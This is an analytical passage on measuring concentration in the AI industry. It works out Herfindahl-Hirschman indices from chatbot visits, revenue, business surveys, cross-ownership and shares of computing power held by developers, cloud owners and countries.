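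Some website owners count how many visitors each chatbot sends them, but these referrals are a poor measure of how much people use a chatbot because they depend heavily on how often it shows links. Search Engine Land (2026) put ChatGPT's share of referrals at roughly 84% in December 2025, with Perplexity at 8.9% and Claude at 0.6%. One month earlier, ChatGPT referrals in the same data had fallen by about half, probably because OpenAI had changed a model.

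Competition authorities usually prefer to measure market share by revenue, because it gives more weight to the customers who are worth most to a seller. Anthropic's share can look very different when measured by web visits instead. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). In September, Claude had 9.8% of chatbot web visits. For Anthropic's share of revenue to be that low, all developers together would have had to earn over $170 billion in the quarter. Web visits leave out sales through the API, which make up about 45% of Anthropic's revenue, according to *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026).

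A full set of revenue shares can't yet be calculated. Anthropic's figures come from its IPO filing, and OpenAI had published nothing comparable by late October 2026. In *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, Forlini (2026) expected OpenAI's accounts to look different because of its large consumer business. Google's income from Gemini is spread across advertising, cloud services and office software.

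Surveys of business customers partly fill the gap, but their results differ. In a mid-2025 survey, Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic at 32% of business use, OpenAI at 25%, Google at 20%, Meta at 9% and DeepSeek at 1%. In its year-end report, Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated shares of business spending at 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. a16z, another investment firm, put OpenAI at about 56% of spending at around the same time. Each firm has a stake in the company its survey ranked first, Menlo in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI. The surveys may also differ in the size of the companies sampled and in whether they count office assistants along with API access.

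The a16z report also cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which around 85% had adopted OpenAI's products and nearly 55% had adopted Anthropic's. Those percentages add up to about 140% because many companies use both. Because they are adoption rates, squaring them would produce a meaningless HHI.

Tokens measure how much work models process, but they give little weight to expensive models. By Minevich's figures for OpenRouter in 2026, Anthropic had about 12% of tokens and half of spending. It would therefore contribute 144 points to an HHI based on tokens and 2,500 to one based on spending. A model that produces long chains of reasoning also gains token share without completing more tasks. Revenue seems the best unit for business customers, who pay for nearly everything they use. For consumer chatbots, where most people pay nothing, time spent would be better than revenue or visits.

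### From incomplete shares to an index

Published shares rarely add up to 100%, but an analyst can still calculate a range for the HHI. The minimum is the sum of the squares of the known shares. If the missing firms together hold R percent and none has more than c percent, they add at most R × c points. Sensor Tower's three shares contribute 3,026 points. The other chatbots together hold 15.6%, and none has as much as 5%, so they add at most 78 points. The same method gives the ranges below.

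| What is counted | Period | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models on offer (LM Market Cap) | Live tracker | OpenAI, 21.6% | 779 |
| Business use (Menlo Ventures) | Mid-2025 | Anthropic, 32% | 2,130–2,250 |
| Business spending (Menlo Ventures) | Late 2025 | Anthropic, 40% | 2,770–2,910 |
| Business spending (a16z) | Around the end of 2025 | OpenAI, 56% | 3,140–5,070 |
| Chatbot users (Monavista Daily) | June 2026 | ChatGPT, 46.4% | 3,030–3,100 |
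| Chatbot web visits (Momentic) | October 2026 | ChatGPT, 56.6% | 3,970 |
| Web and app sessions (EconoTimes) | September 2026 | ChatGPT, 81% | 6,560–6,750 |
| Referrals to websites (Search Engine Land) | December 2025 | ChatGPT, 84% | 7,160 |

Every figure except the count of models is above 1,800, the level above which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. It is therefore fairly safe to call this market highly concentrated in 2025 and 2026, whichever measure of use or spending an authority prefers. The exact value of the index is much less certain. The range for a16z's survey is wide because the missing 44% could belong mostly to one rival or be split among many.

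The web-visit figures cover only seven chatbots. Momentic leaves out Meta AI, which people use inside Meta's apps, and Chinese assistants such as Doubao. Including them would lower all seven shares. If the missing services received a fifth of all visits, for example, ChatGPT's share would fall from 56.6% to 45.3%, and the seven chatbots would contribute about 2,540 points to the index instead of 3,970.

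The HHI can also fall while the leading firms' combined share rises. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had 88% of web visits in May 2025 and 93% in October 2026. The HHI fell from about 6,350 to 3,970 over that period because Gemini and Claude took share from ChatGPT as well as from smaller rivals. The consultancy Fideres reports a similar rise in the three chatbots' combined share, from about 85% to 91% in a year, and treats it as a sign of consolidation. Users dissatisfied with ChatGPT had stronger alternatives in 2026 than in 2025, but small developers found it harder to compete.

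### A falling index with an outdated label

Du's study contains a rare series of HHI estimates for language models over time.

| Quarter | HHI | Du's label | Label under the 2023 US guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 4,558 | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| Early 2024 | 3,215 | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2,650 | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |
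| Early 2025 | 2,290 | Moderately concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| Early 2026 | 2,086 | Moderately concentrated | Highly concentrated |

Du used the cut-offs from the 2010 guidelines, which the agencies had replaced more than two years before the paper appeared. Under those guidelines, a market was moderately concentrated if its index was between 1,500 and 2,500. Under the current threshold of 1,800, the market was highly concentrated throughout. Du estimated that DeepSeek had 13% of the market in 2026. If it bought a developer with 4%, the index would rise by 104 points, just enough to trigger the current presumption against a merger.

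A bigger problem is that other researchers can't check Du's market shares, including the 34% for OpenAI and the 13% for DeepSeek. Du combined 62 historical price records, a database of models' training costs and characteristics, and OpenRouter prices for 318 models. None of these sources shows how much anyone bought. Du acknowledges estimating the shares from proxies because data on volumes were lacking, but doesn't name the proxies or explain how they were converted into shares.

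The series depends almost entirely on OpenAI's share, which fell from 65% to 34% according to Du. The square of that share fell by 3,069 points, more than the index as a whole, because rivals' growth added back about 600. If the other firms kept their relative sizes but OpenAI's share in early 2026 were 27%, as in Menlo's estimate of business spending, the index would be about 1,870. With a16z's 56%, it would be about 3,550.

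The direction of the series is more credible than its level. Menlo's surveys also show OpenAI's share of business use falling, from half at the end of 2023 to a quarter by mid-2025, and ChatGPT's share of web visits fell too. But the data do not support Du's conclusion that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action is less urgent. An index of 2,086 corresponds to fewer than five equal-sized firms, and Du estimates that four firms still held 81% of the market.

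### Developer, host or application

A customer's payment often passes through several firms. Suppose customers pay an application maker $100, the application maker pays a host $30, and the host pays the developer $20. The three firms report $150 of revenue between them, although customers spent only $100. An authority that put all three in one market would count some of the money two or three times. It could avoid this by counting revenue at only one level, or by counting only what each firm keeps, which here is $70, $10 and $20.

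Accounting practice can change the shares even at a single level. When a cloud company sells access to a developer's model, the developer might record the full price as revenue or only the part that the cloud company passes on. Two developers with identical sales could then report quite different revenues.

The choice of level has the largest effect on open-weight models. Suppose such a model handles 40% of all use, split equally among 20 hosts. This use adds 1,600 points to the HHI if the authority assigns it to the developer, but 80 if the authority assigns it to the hosts, because each host has a 2% share.

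The hosts are the better choice for assessing who can raise prices, because they set the price and the developer can't take back the weights. But the developer still decides whether to publish the next version, and it can attach conditions to its licence, as Meta did when it excluded the largest companies from free use of Llama. An authority that wants to know whose decisions will shape the market in two years should therefore look at developers as well.

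Neither method captures companies that run an open-weight model on their own computers. Download counts are one possible substitute. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) tracks developers' shares of downloads over time. But download counts don't show how much a model is used, since a hobbyist who tries it once and a bank that runs it for a million customers may each download it once.

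Models built from other models raise a related problem. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which may belong to a rival. Suppose the rival has 40% of the market, the developer that copied it has 20% and an unrelated developer has the remaining 40%. Counting the three developers separately gives an HHI of 3,600. If the authority counts the first two as one because one's model was trained on the other's, the index rises to 5,200.

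For prices, 3,600 is the right figure because the distilled model takes customers from the model it learned from, and the distilled model's seller sets its own price. 5,200 would be relevant if the rival could cut off access to its model's answers and the copying developer then fell behind. An authority could test this by checking whether the copying developer's models kept improving when it had no access. The same reasoning applies to a company that downloads an open-weight model and trains it further, except that nobody can withdraw the copy it already has.

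### What pooling hides

A general-purpose model has many uses, and combining sales across them can hide monopolies. Suppose AI has ten uses of equal size, and a different firm makes all the sales in each. Every firm has 10% of total sales, so the pooled HHI is 10 × 10² = 1,000, but the HHI within each use is 10,000. The pooled HHI would also be 1,000 if each firm had a tenth of the sales in every use, although customers would then have ten suppliers to choose from instead of one.

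The error always runs in the same direction. If the uses are weighted by size, then

average HHI of the separate uses − pooled HHI = sum of the variances of each firm's share across uses

A variance can't be negative, so the pooled index can't exceed the average for the separate uses. The two are equal only if each firm's share is the same in every use. In the example, each firm has 100% of one use and none of the other nine, so the variance of its shares is 900. The variances for the ten firms add up to 9,000, which is the gap between the two figures.

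Pooling can also make a harmful merger look harmless. If two firms in the example instead split the tenth use equally, each has 5% of the pooled market, and a merger between them raises the pooled HHI by 50 points, from 950 to 1,000. That is far below any threshold for concern. In the use where they compete, the merger raises the index from 5,000 to 10,000 and leaves customers with a single supplier.

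Real shares vary widely across uses, though less than in the example. *Which AI chatbot does each industry depend on?* (locaihost_data, 2026) examined which chatbots sent visitors to 2,429 large websites. ChatGPT accounted for 83.5% of these visitors at the typical university site but only 39.6% at news sites. Fideres notes that OpenAI has a high share of consumer use, while Anthropic leads in business use through APIs and in writing code. OpenRouter's data show the same kind of specialisation.

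Pooling countries in the same way also hides which service leads in each one. In September 2026, Gemini had 44.8% of web visits in Italy and ChatGPT had 43.5%, according to Momentic. Italy's HHI was about 3,960, almost the same as the worldwide HHI a month later, when ChatGPT's global share was more than twice Gemini's. In Britain, where ChatGPT had 68.2%, the HHI was about 5,030.

Pooling is still correct where supply substitution is easy, but separate indices are more informative elsewhere. An authority could calculate both. The choice hardly matters unless the results are far apart, in which case the authority needs evidence on how quickly sellers have entered new uses in the past.

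### Partial ownership

The ordinary HHI treats firms as either independent or merged, but several AI developers have rivals or suppliers among their shareholders. Fideres reports that Amazon, which also sells its own models, has committed up to about $33 billion to Anthropic and has a separate $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI and took one in Anthropic in a November 2025 deal, in which Nvidia committed up to $10 billion. Google, which owns Gemini, has also invested in Anthropic.

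A company that owns part of a rival has less reason to compete with it, because it gets back some of the profit on the customers it loses. The modified HHI, which the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop set out in this form in 2000, includes this effect:

modified HHI = Σⱼ Σₖ sⱼ × sₖ × wⱼₖ

Here sⱼ and sₖ are the shares of firms j and k, and wⱼₖ is the value that j's managers place on a dollar of k's profit, compared with a dollar of their own firm's. For a firm and itself, w is 1, so those terms add up to the ordinary HHI. The other terms are the addition for cross-ownership. The weight depends on two things for each investor i, its share β of a firm's profit and its share γ of control over the firm:

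wⱼₖ = Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢₖ / Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢⱼ

In October 2026, Google's Gemini had 24.7% of chatbot web visits and Anthropic's Claude had 11.7%. The product of those shares is 289. For this calculation only, we assume that Google is entitled to 10% of Anthropic's profit.

| Assumed relationship | Addition to the HHI | Modified HHI |
|---|---|---|
| No stake | 0 | 3,970 |
| 10% of profit, no control | 29 | 4,000 |
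| Full merger | 578 | 4,550 |
| 10% of profit, full control | 2,919 | 6,890 |

A small stake with full control adds more to the index than a complete merger. If Google controlled Anthropic but received only 10% of its profit, it would gain by making Anthropic give up $9 to bring Gemini $1. Google would lose 90 cents on its stake and keep the whole dollar from Gemini. After a full merger, it would bear the entire $9 loss.

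The result is even more sensitive when one investor holds stakes in two rivals. Suppose an investor has 10% of the profits and votes of both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chatbots had 56.6% and 11.7% of visits. If the other 90% of each company belongs to a single owner with no stake in the rival, the modified index rises by about 16 points. If thousands of small shareholders hold that 90% instead, the formula gives their interests almost no weight, and the index rises by about 1,320 points, as it would if the two companies merged. Neither case describes the two companies exactly.

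The evidence suggests that outside investors have little control over Anthropic. According to press reports collected in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), the company's seven founders will keep 50.1% of the votes on shareholder matters after the stock market listing, and a separate trust will appoint most of the board. But Anthropic relies on competitors for much of its computing power, according to one of the reports. A supplier that could delay new chips or raise their price might influence Anthropic without holding any votes, and the modified HHI has no term for this kind of influence.

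The formula also comes from a model in which firms sell identical products and choose how much to produce, which describes chatbots poorly. An authority would do better to calculate the ordinary HHI and use the modified version to test which assumptions about control would change its decision. In the example with no control, the stake hardly matters. If an investor appears able to direct a rival's prices or releases, the authority should treat the two as one firm, as it would after a merger.

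### Use that nobody buys

Developers also use their own models to write code, run experiments and generate training data for new models. This use produces no revenue, and outside data firms can't see it. Suppose developer A sells 30 units of model use and uses another 30 itself, while developer B sells 70 and uses none. Counting internal use raises A's share from 30% to 46% and lowers the HHI from 5,800 to about 5,030.

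Whether to count A's 30 units depends on what A would do if prices rose. If A would sell some of them to outside customers, they limit B's ability to charge more and should be counted. If A values its own research so highly that it would sell nothing extra, they have no effect on the price. A developer short of chips faces this choice because the chips its researchers use could also serve customers.

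Use inside a company's other products is nearly as hard to measure. Microsoft's Copilot had 0.7% of chatbot web visits in October 2026, but Momentic points out that most people use it inside Windows, the Edge browser and office software. Even its web visits were easy to miscount, because Microsoft moved the service to a new web address that autumn. Counting only the old address would have shown a 52% fall in one month when total visits were flat.

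To include such use, an authority would have to ask companies for their own records of tokens or computing time. It would also have to put a value on use that has no price. It could apply the list price, but this overstates the value of use that the company would stop if it had to pay. Computing cost is easier to verify, but it gives more weight to inefficient models.

### Shares that change within months

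Critics can fairly object that an index for one date means little when the best model changes every few months. The OECD reports that the number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years. Küsters and Kullas warned of a winner-takes-all outcome in 2024, but two years later they found that competition between models was stronger than they had expected. They add that competitive positions can reverse several times during a European investigation, which typically takes three to five years.

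Market shares can quickly become outdated. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled, from $4.7 billion at the start of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter, according to Williams (2026) in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, and reached about $17 billion in the third. If Anthropic had started the year with 20% of the market and its rivals' revenue had stayed constant, its share would have been 47% by the third quarter. Rivals' revenue surely grew as well, but an authority using January figures would have badly underestimated Anthropic's share by September.

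Averaging shares over time can correct for rapid changes, but it can also hide market power, as pooling uses can. Suppose two developers take turns as leader, each with 90% of sales for six months. The HHI is 8,200 at every moment, but over a year each has half of sales and the index is 5,000. The annual figure is better if customers can change supplier whenever the leader changes, while 8,200 is better if they sign long contracts with whoever leads when they buy.

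Turnover among models is also a poor measure of turnover among developers. OpenAI can replace its best model three times and keep the same users. A simple measure of turnover among developers is the sum of all gains in share over a period, which equals the sum of all losses. Among the seven chatbots that Momentic tracks, this sum was 20 percentage points of web visits between October 2025 and October 2026. ChatGPT lost 16.5 points, Gemini gained 10.7 and Claude gained 9.4. This is fast by the standards of most industries but far slower than model turnover on OpenRouter.

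ChatGPT was also first in every month of the series, and its monthly web visits stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion from July 2025 to October 2026. An authority that looked only at the succession of leading models would miss this stability. ChatGPT's share fell because people visited its rivals more often. The HHI by developer, calculated monthly, shows the long decline from over 6,000 and the levelling off at around 3,900 since April 2026. Küsters and Kullas recommend that the European Commission assess the market monthly.

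Market shares have been less stable among business customers, where OpenAI's share of use halved in about 18 months by Menlo's count. Fideres expects them to become more stable as companies build their working methods, software connections and staff training around one developer's models, although it says better AI tools could make moving such work easier. There are early signs that Claude's users are becoming more loyal. Rijo reports that 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it six months later, up from 25%, although more than half still left.

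## Measuring share of computing power

Analysts can measure concentration by comparing developers' shares of computing power, or compute. Developers need a great deal of compute to train the strongest models, and more to run many copies of them at once. Analysts can count the chips that supply it without first defining a market, so they don't have to decide whether chatbots compete with search engines or coding assistants. The count also includes the chips that developers use for their own research, which sales figures miss.

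Chips are also easier to trace than users or tokens. Five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) supply the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI chips. Factories in Taiwan package almost all the advanced ones (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), so customs records show where many of them go.

To measure shares of computing power, the analyst counts the chips of each type, converts the counts to a common unit of performance, assigns the chips to holders, and calculates shares and an HHI. Assigning chips to holders is the hardest step to settle, because the company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it.

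### Counting and converting chips

Chip makers seldom publish how many chips they sell. The research organisation Epoch AI, which produces the most detailed public estimates, works mainly from the makers' reported revenue and outside estimates of average prices. If a maker earns $30 billion from a chip that costs $30,000 on average, it has sold a million chips. If the true average price is 10% lower, it has sold about 11% more. Counting known data centres instead misses most of the total. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10 to 20% of capacity.

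The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines it through the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can perform per second according to its specification:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak speed / H100's peak speed)

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these operations per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast and Amazon's Trainium2 about 0.66 times as fast, so a company with 100,000 of each chip has 396,000 H100-equivalents. This conversion can change shares a great deal. By one estimate, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing power, because it relies more on slower chips.

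A chip's usefulness depends on its memory, its connections to other chips and reliable software, as well as its rated speed. These other factors matter more for running a model than for training one, so Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes a separate index for running models that accounts for memory and communication between chips. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in one year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

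The choice of unit affects shares only if holders have different mixes of chips. Suppose two companies each have 100 H100-equivalents, but the first company's chips do twice as much work when running models. Each company has 50% of training capacity, which gives an HHI of 5,000. The first has 67% of the capacity for running models, which gives an HHI of about 5,560. An analyst can calculate both HHIs and should worry about the choice of unit only when they differ by much more than this.

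### Who holds a rented chip

Suppose cloud providers A, B and C own all the compute in the world, with 50, 30 and 20 units respectively. A developer that owns no compute rents 30 units from A and 20 from B. The providers use the rest themselves.

| Holder | Owns | Uses | Controls, if A can end its contract at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Cloud B | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Cloud C | 20 | 20 | 20 |
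| Developer | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| HHI | 3,800 | 3,400 | 3,400 |

A is the largest holder when computing power is counted by ownership, and the developer has no share. The developer becomes the largest, with half of the total, when computing power is counted by use. Switching from ownership to use lowers the HHI by 400 points, even though the chips and contracts are the same.

The last column depends on the contracts. B has committed its 20 units for five years, while A can withdraw its 30 at any time. The developer can therefore rely on only 20 units, and A is again the largest holder. The index is 3,400, the same as for use, so an authority that looked only at the index would not notice that the largest company is different.

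Counting computing power by owner shows who collects the rent and chooses the next customer. Counting it by contracted use shows who can train or run a large model now. Counting it by the power to cut off supply shows who could stop that work. That power depends on notice periods, penalties and whether the customer can find other chips. Other chips are easy to find when cloud providers have spare capacity, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a tight market in which rental prices had risen by about 30% during the year.

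An organisation can hold this power without owning or renting any chips. The US government would have a share of zero in every column of the table, but after it tightened its export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, official sales of Nvidia chips to China paused and Huawei became the leading source of AI computing power there.

### Estimates by owner

Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta about 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Together these five companies, which analysts call hyperscalers, owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024 (Epoch AI).

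The squares of their five shares add up to about 1,240. No other company is likely to own more than Oracle's 5%, so the HHI for ownership of AI chips is at most about 1,380. That is below the US threshold of 1,800 and far below nearly all the figures for chatbots and business spending on models.

Epoch AI estimated how Nvidia's chips were divided among owners, starting from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud and internet customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. It used analysts' estimates to split that half among these customers and checked the results against their capital spending. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11% in 2024. Epoch AI raised this to about 13% for 2025 because an unchanged share would have meant that Nvidia chips made up a shrinking part of Meta's rapidly growing investment, which seemed unlikely.

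Epoch AI's 90% range for Google's own TPU chips runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Two companies' ranges can overlap even when it is fairly certain which company has more computing power, because their estimates share some of the same error. For example, if Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI assumed, the estimates for all its customers are too low.

Companies rank differently by cloud revenue than by AI compute. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon had 28% of the cloud market and Microsoft 20%, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Google owns more AI compute than either but uses much of it for its own research, search engine and advertising, which bring in no cloud revenue. The cloud figures also include ordinary storage and computing that don't need AI chips.

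### Estimates by user

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, so they hardly appear in chip ownership figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates the chips that five leading developers used for research, training and running models at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
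| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

Among these five, the HHI is about 2,220, close to the minimum of 2,000 for five firms. If any one developer's figure is set to either end of its range and the others are kept at their medians, the index stays between about 2,160 and 2,450. The developers' ranking is much less certain, since DeepMind could easily have had more compute than OpenAI.

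These shares leave out all other users. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025, if companies took three months to install the chips they bought. OpenAI had 11% of that total, and the five developers together had 38%. If no other user had more than OpenAI, the HHI was between about 330 and 1,000. If installation took six months, the equivalent of only about 12 million H100s was operating, and OpenAI's share was nearly 15%.

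An analyst who measures shares of computing power does not have to decide which products compete, but still has to decide which chips to count. Many of the chips not used for frontier models run systems that recommend posts and advertisements, generate video or serve smaller language models. If their owners could quickly switch those chips to frontier models, it is better to include them in the total. Meta could probably switch some of its recommendation chips, although it would lose advertising revenue.

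The estimates for the five developers differ in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to chips by assuming that OpenAI added chip models in the same proportions as Nvidia was selling them. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion. The result was 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

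To estimate DeepMind's computing power, Epoch AI began with the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumed that 69% were already operating, and assigned 46% of those to DeepMind. The 46% figure could be as low as 32% or as high as 67%. It is based partly on Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business, and partly on what Epoch AI calls guesswork.

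Anthropic's figure depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI, as a rival, has reasons to distort this number, and other evidence suggests a lower one. Measured by power, Anthropic had 74% as much capacity as OpenAI at the end of 2025, but it spent only 42% as much on cloud computing during the year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, many of which were Amazon's. Both explanations are plausible, and either would make annual spending a poor guide to capacity in December.

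Accounting differences also affect the comparison. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for that compute and records all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes it. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue when Microsoft sold access to its models, and it paid for none of the compute, so Epoch AI leaves this compute out. Including it could increase OpenAI's total by as much as 25%, which would raise its share of the five developers' combined compute from 28% to 33%. To measure how much compute a developer could redirect to research, an analyst should leave out the compute that cloud providers use to serve their own customers for both companies, because the developer may have no control over it.

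By late 2026 these shares were out of date. That year Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. If Anthropic had been renting only Colossus 1 at the end of 2025, its share of the five would have been 24% instead of 19%, and SpaceXAI's would have been 5% instead of 10%. The HHI by use would have been about 140 points higher, and the HHI by owner would have been the same. Anthropic would also have depended on a direct competitor for a fifth of its compute.

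Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing faster than the rest. If two developers with 20% of the world's compute quadruple their capacity each year while the total triples, their share will double to 40% in about two and a half years, though investment may not sustain that growth for so long.

### Estimates by country

An analyst can assign a chip to the country where it is located or to the country where its owner or user is headquartered. By location, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute was 78%.

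China's share is lower when measured by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure excludes chips smuggled into China despite US export controls. Epoch AI estimates these at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world total. Including them would raise China's share to roughly 8%, with a range of 7 to 13%, which spans more percentage points than the original estimate.

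Customs records have the same weakness, since smugglers have an incentive to falsify them. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Comparing the two countries' records revealed this gap, but the comparison would miss any shipment that neither country recorded. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the figures for China in Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters as lower bounds.

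Rented foreign capacity is even harder to assign to a country. If a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company, the chips count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. Use is the right basis for estimating what the developer can build this year, because it can train a model on the rented chips. The chips therefore add to China's present capability, but they also leave it dependent on the United States, because the American company could end the contract or the US government could order it to.

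An HHI that groups compute by the country where it is located would be between about 5,280 and 5,460, provided no third country has more compute than China. This treats all compute in the United States as having a single holder. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, caution that neither a company's headquarters nor a facility's location establishes government control. The US government has shown that it can stop chip exports, but directing the chips that Google and Microsoft already run domestically would be a much greater step. The figure therefore mostly reflects a power that the government has not used.

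National totals also don't show how much compute a country can bring together at one site. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the example of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The concentration index depends far more on how an analyst assigns chips to companies than on counting errors. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 65% of the world's total, so assigning chips to their designers gives a much higher index than assigning them to their owners.

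| Compute assigned to | Largest holder | Approximate HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Country of location | United States, 72% | 5,280–5,460 |
| Chip designer | Nvidia, 65% | 4,570–4,840 |
| User, among five developers | OpenAI, 28% | 2,220 |
| Owner | Google, 25% | 1,240–1,380 |
| User, all operating chips | OpenAI, 11% | 330–1,000 |

The figure for chip designers would matter most if Nvidia could choose which developers received its next chips. Nvidia can't recall the chips it has already sold, so it has power only over future capacity.

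### Training models and running them

A developer's total compute doesn't show how much of it goes into building the next model. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training and the rest for running models for users. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. If Anthropic's share was 60%, it would have had about 710,000 H100-equivalents for that work, or 82% of OpenAI's 870,000, although its total compute was only 68% of OpenAI's.

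DeepMind may have had more research compute than either. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $16.8 billion of expenses in 2025 in a category it describes as mainly shared AI research and development. OpenAI spent more on research and development that year, $19 billion, but Google pays less for each unit of compute because it designs its own chips and owns its data centres. The reported expenses also include salaries, data and some costs unrelated to AI, so they are only weak evidence.

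A developer's research compute does not determine the size of its largest training run. Epoch AI found that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments rather than for the final training of models it released. A developer with half its rival's research compute could therefore train an equally large model if it ran fewer experiments.

Total compute is still a useful measure because developers can move many chips between serving users and research. A company that normally uses half its compute to serve users could limit their access for a month and almost double its research compute. It would lose revenue and might break contracts, but a developer that expected a decisive advance might accept that. An analyst could report current research compute as a low estimate and all the compute a developer controls as a high one.

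### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on five tests in mathematics, science and games. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins may explain part of that fall, so it does not directly measure improvements in algorithms. But a chip can clearly do much more work in 2026 than in 2023.

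If all developers learn the same methods, their chips become more productive by the same factor, so their shares of compute remain comparable. If one developer keeps a better method to itself, its share of compute understates its capacity. Suppose A has 60 units of compute and B has 40, but B's methods are twice as efficient as A's. B can do as much as A could with 80 units, so its effective share is 57% (80 of 140) instead of 40%.

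An outsider can rarely measure such an advantage directly. The best evidence is that a developer's models are consistently better or worse than its compute would suggest, but checking this requires a measure of capability. Compute share also becomes somewhat more informative again over time, as researchers change jobs, publish their results and copy one another's methods. Once B's method has spread to A, A's larger stock of chips gives it an advantage again.

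### What companies keep secret

Most of the wide error ranges exist because companies disclose too little. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its power capacity over several years. Nvidia reports in its annual filing that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud services. The company is almost certainly OpenAI, but Nvidia does not name it or give a figure.

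In *AI leaders say they want transparency* (2026), Bachler and two colleagues at Our World in Data argue that AI companies should have to publish how much computing power they use, since they already track it. Such a rule would cost little to follow and would remove much of the guesswork about DeepMind's and Meta's computing power. It would need a standard definition, because developers could otherwise choose whether to report electrical power, chips or spending, and how to treat capacity hosted by others, to suit themselves.

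Published totals would not show who could cut off whose access to computing power. To find out, an authority would need the rental contracts, which it can usually demand in an investigation. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses technical checks on the location of chips as a way to enforce export controls. These checks could also improve the national figures, but they would not identify a customer who uses the chips over the internet from another country.

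### Thresholds for training compute

Some laws use the amount of compute a developer uses rather than its share of the total. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting incidents. The developer can also argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk even though it exceeds the threshold.

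The threshold applies to each model separately, so it does not measure concentration. The law flags ten models above the threshold whether one developer trains all ten or ten developers train one each. If every model uses the same amount of compute, the HHI is 10,000 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

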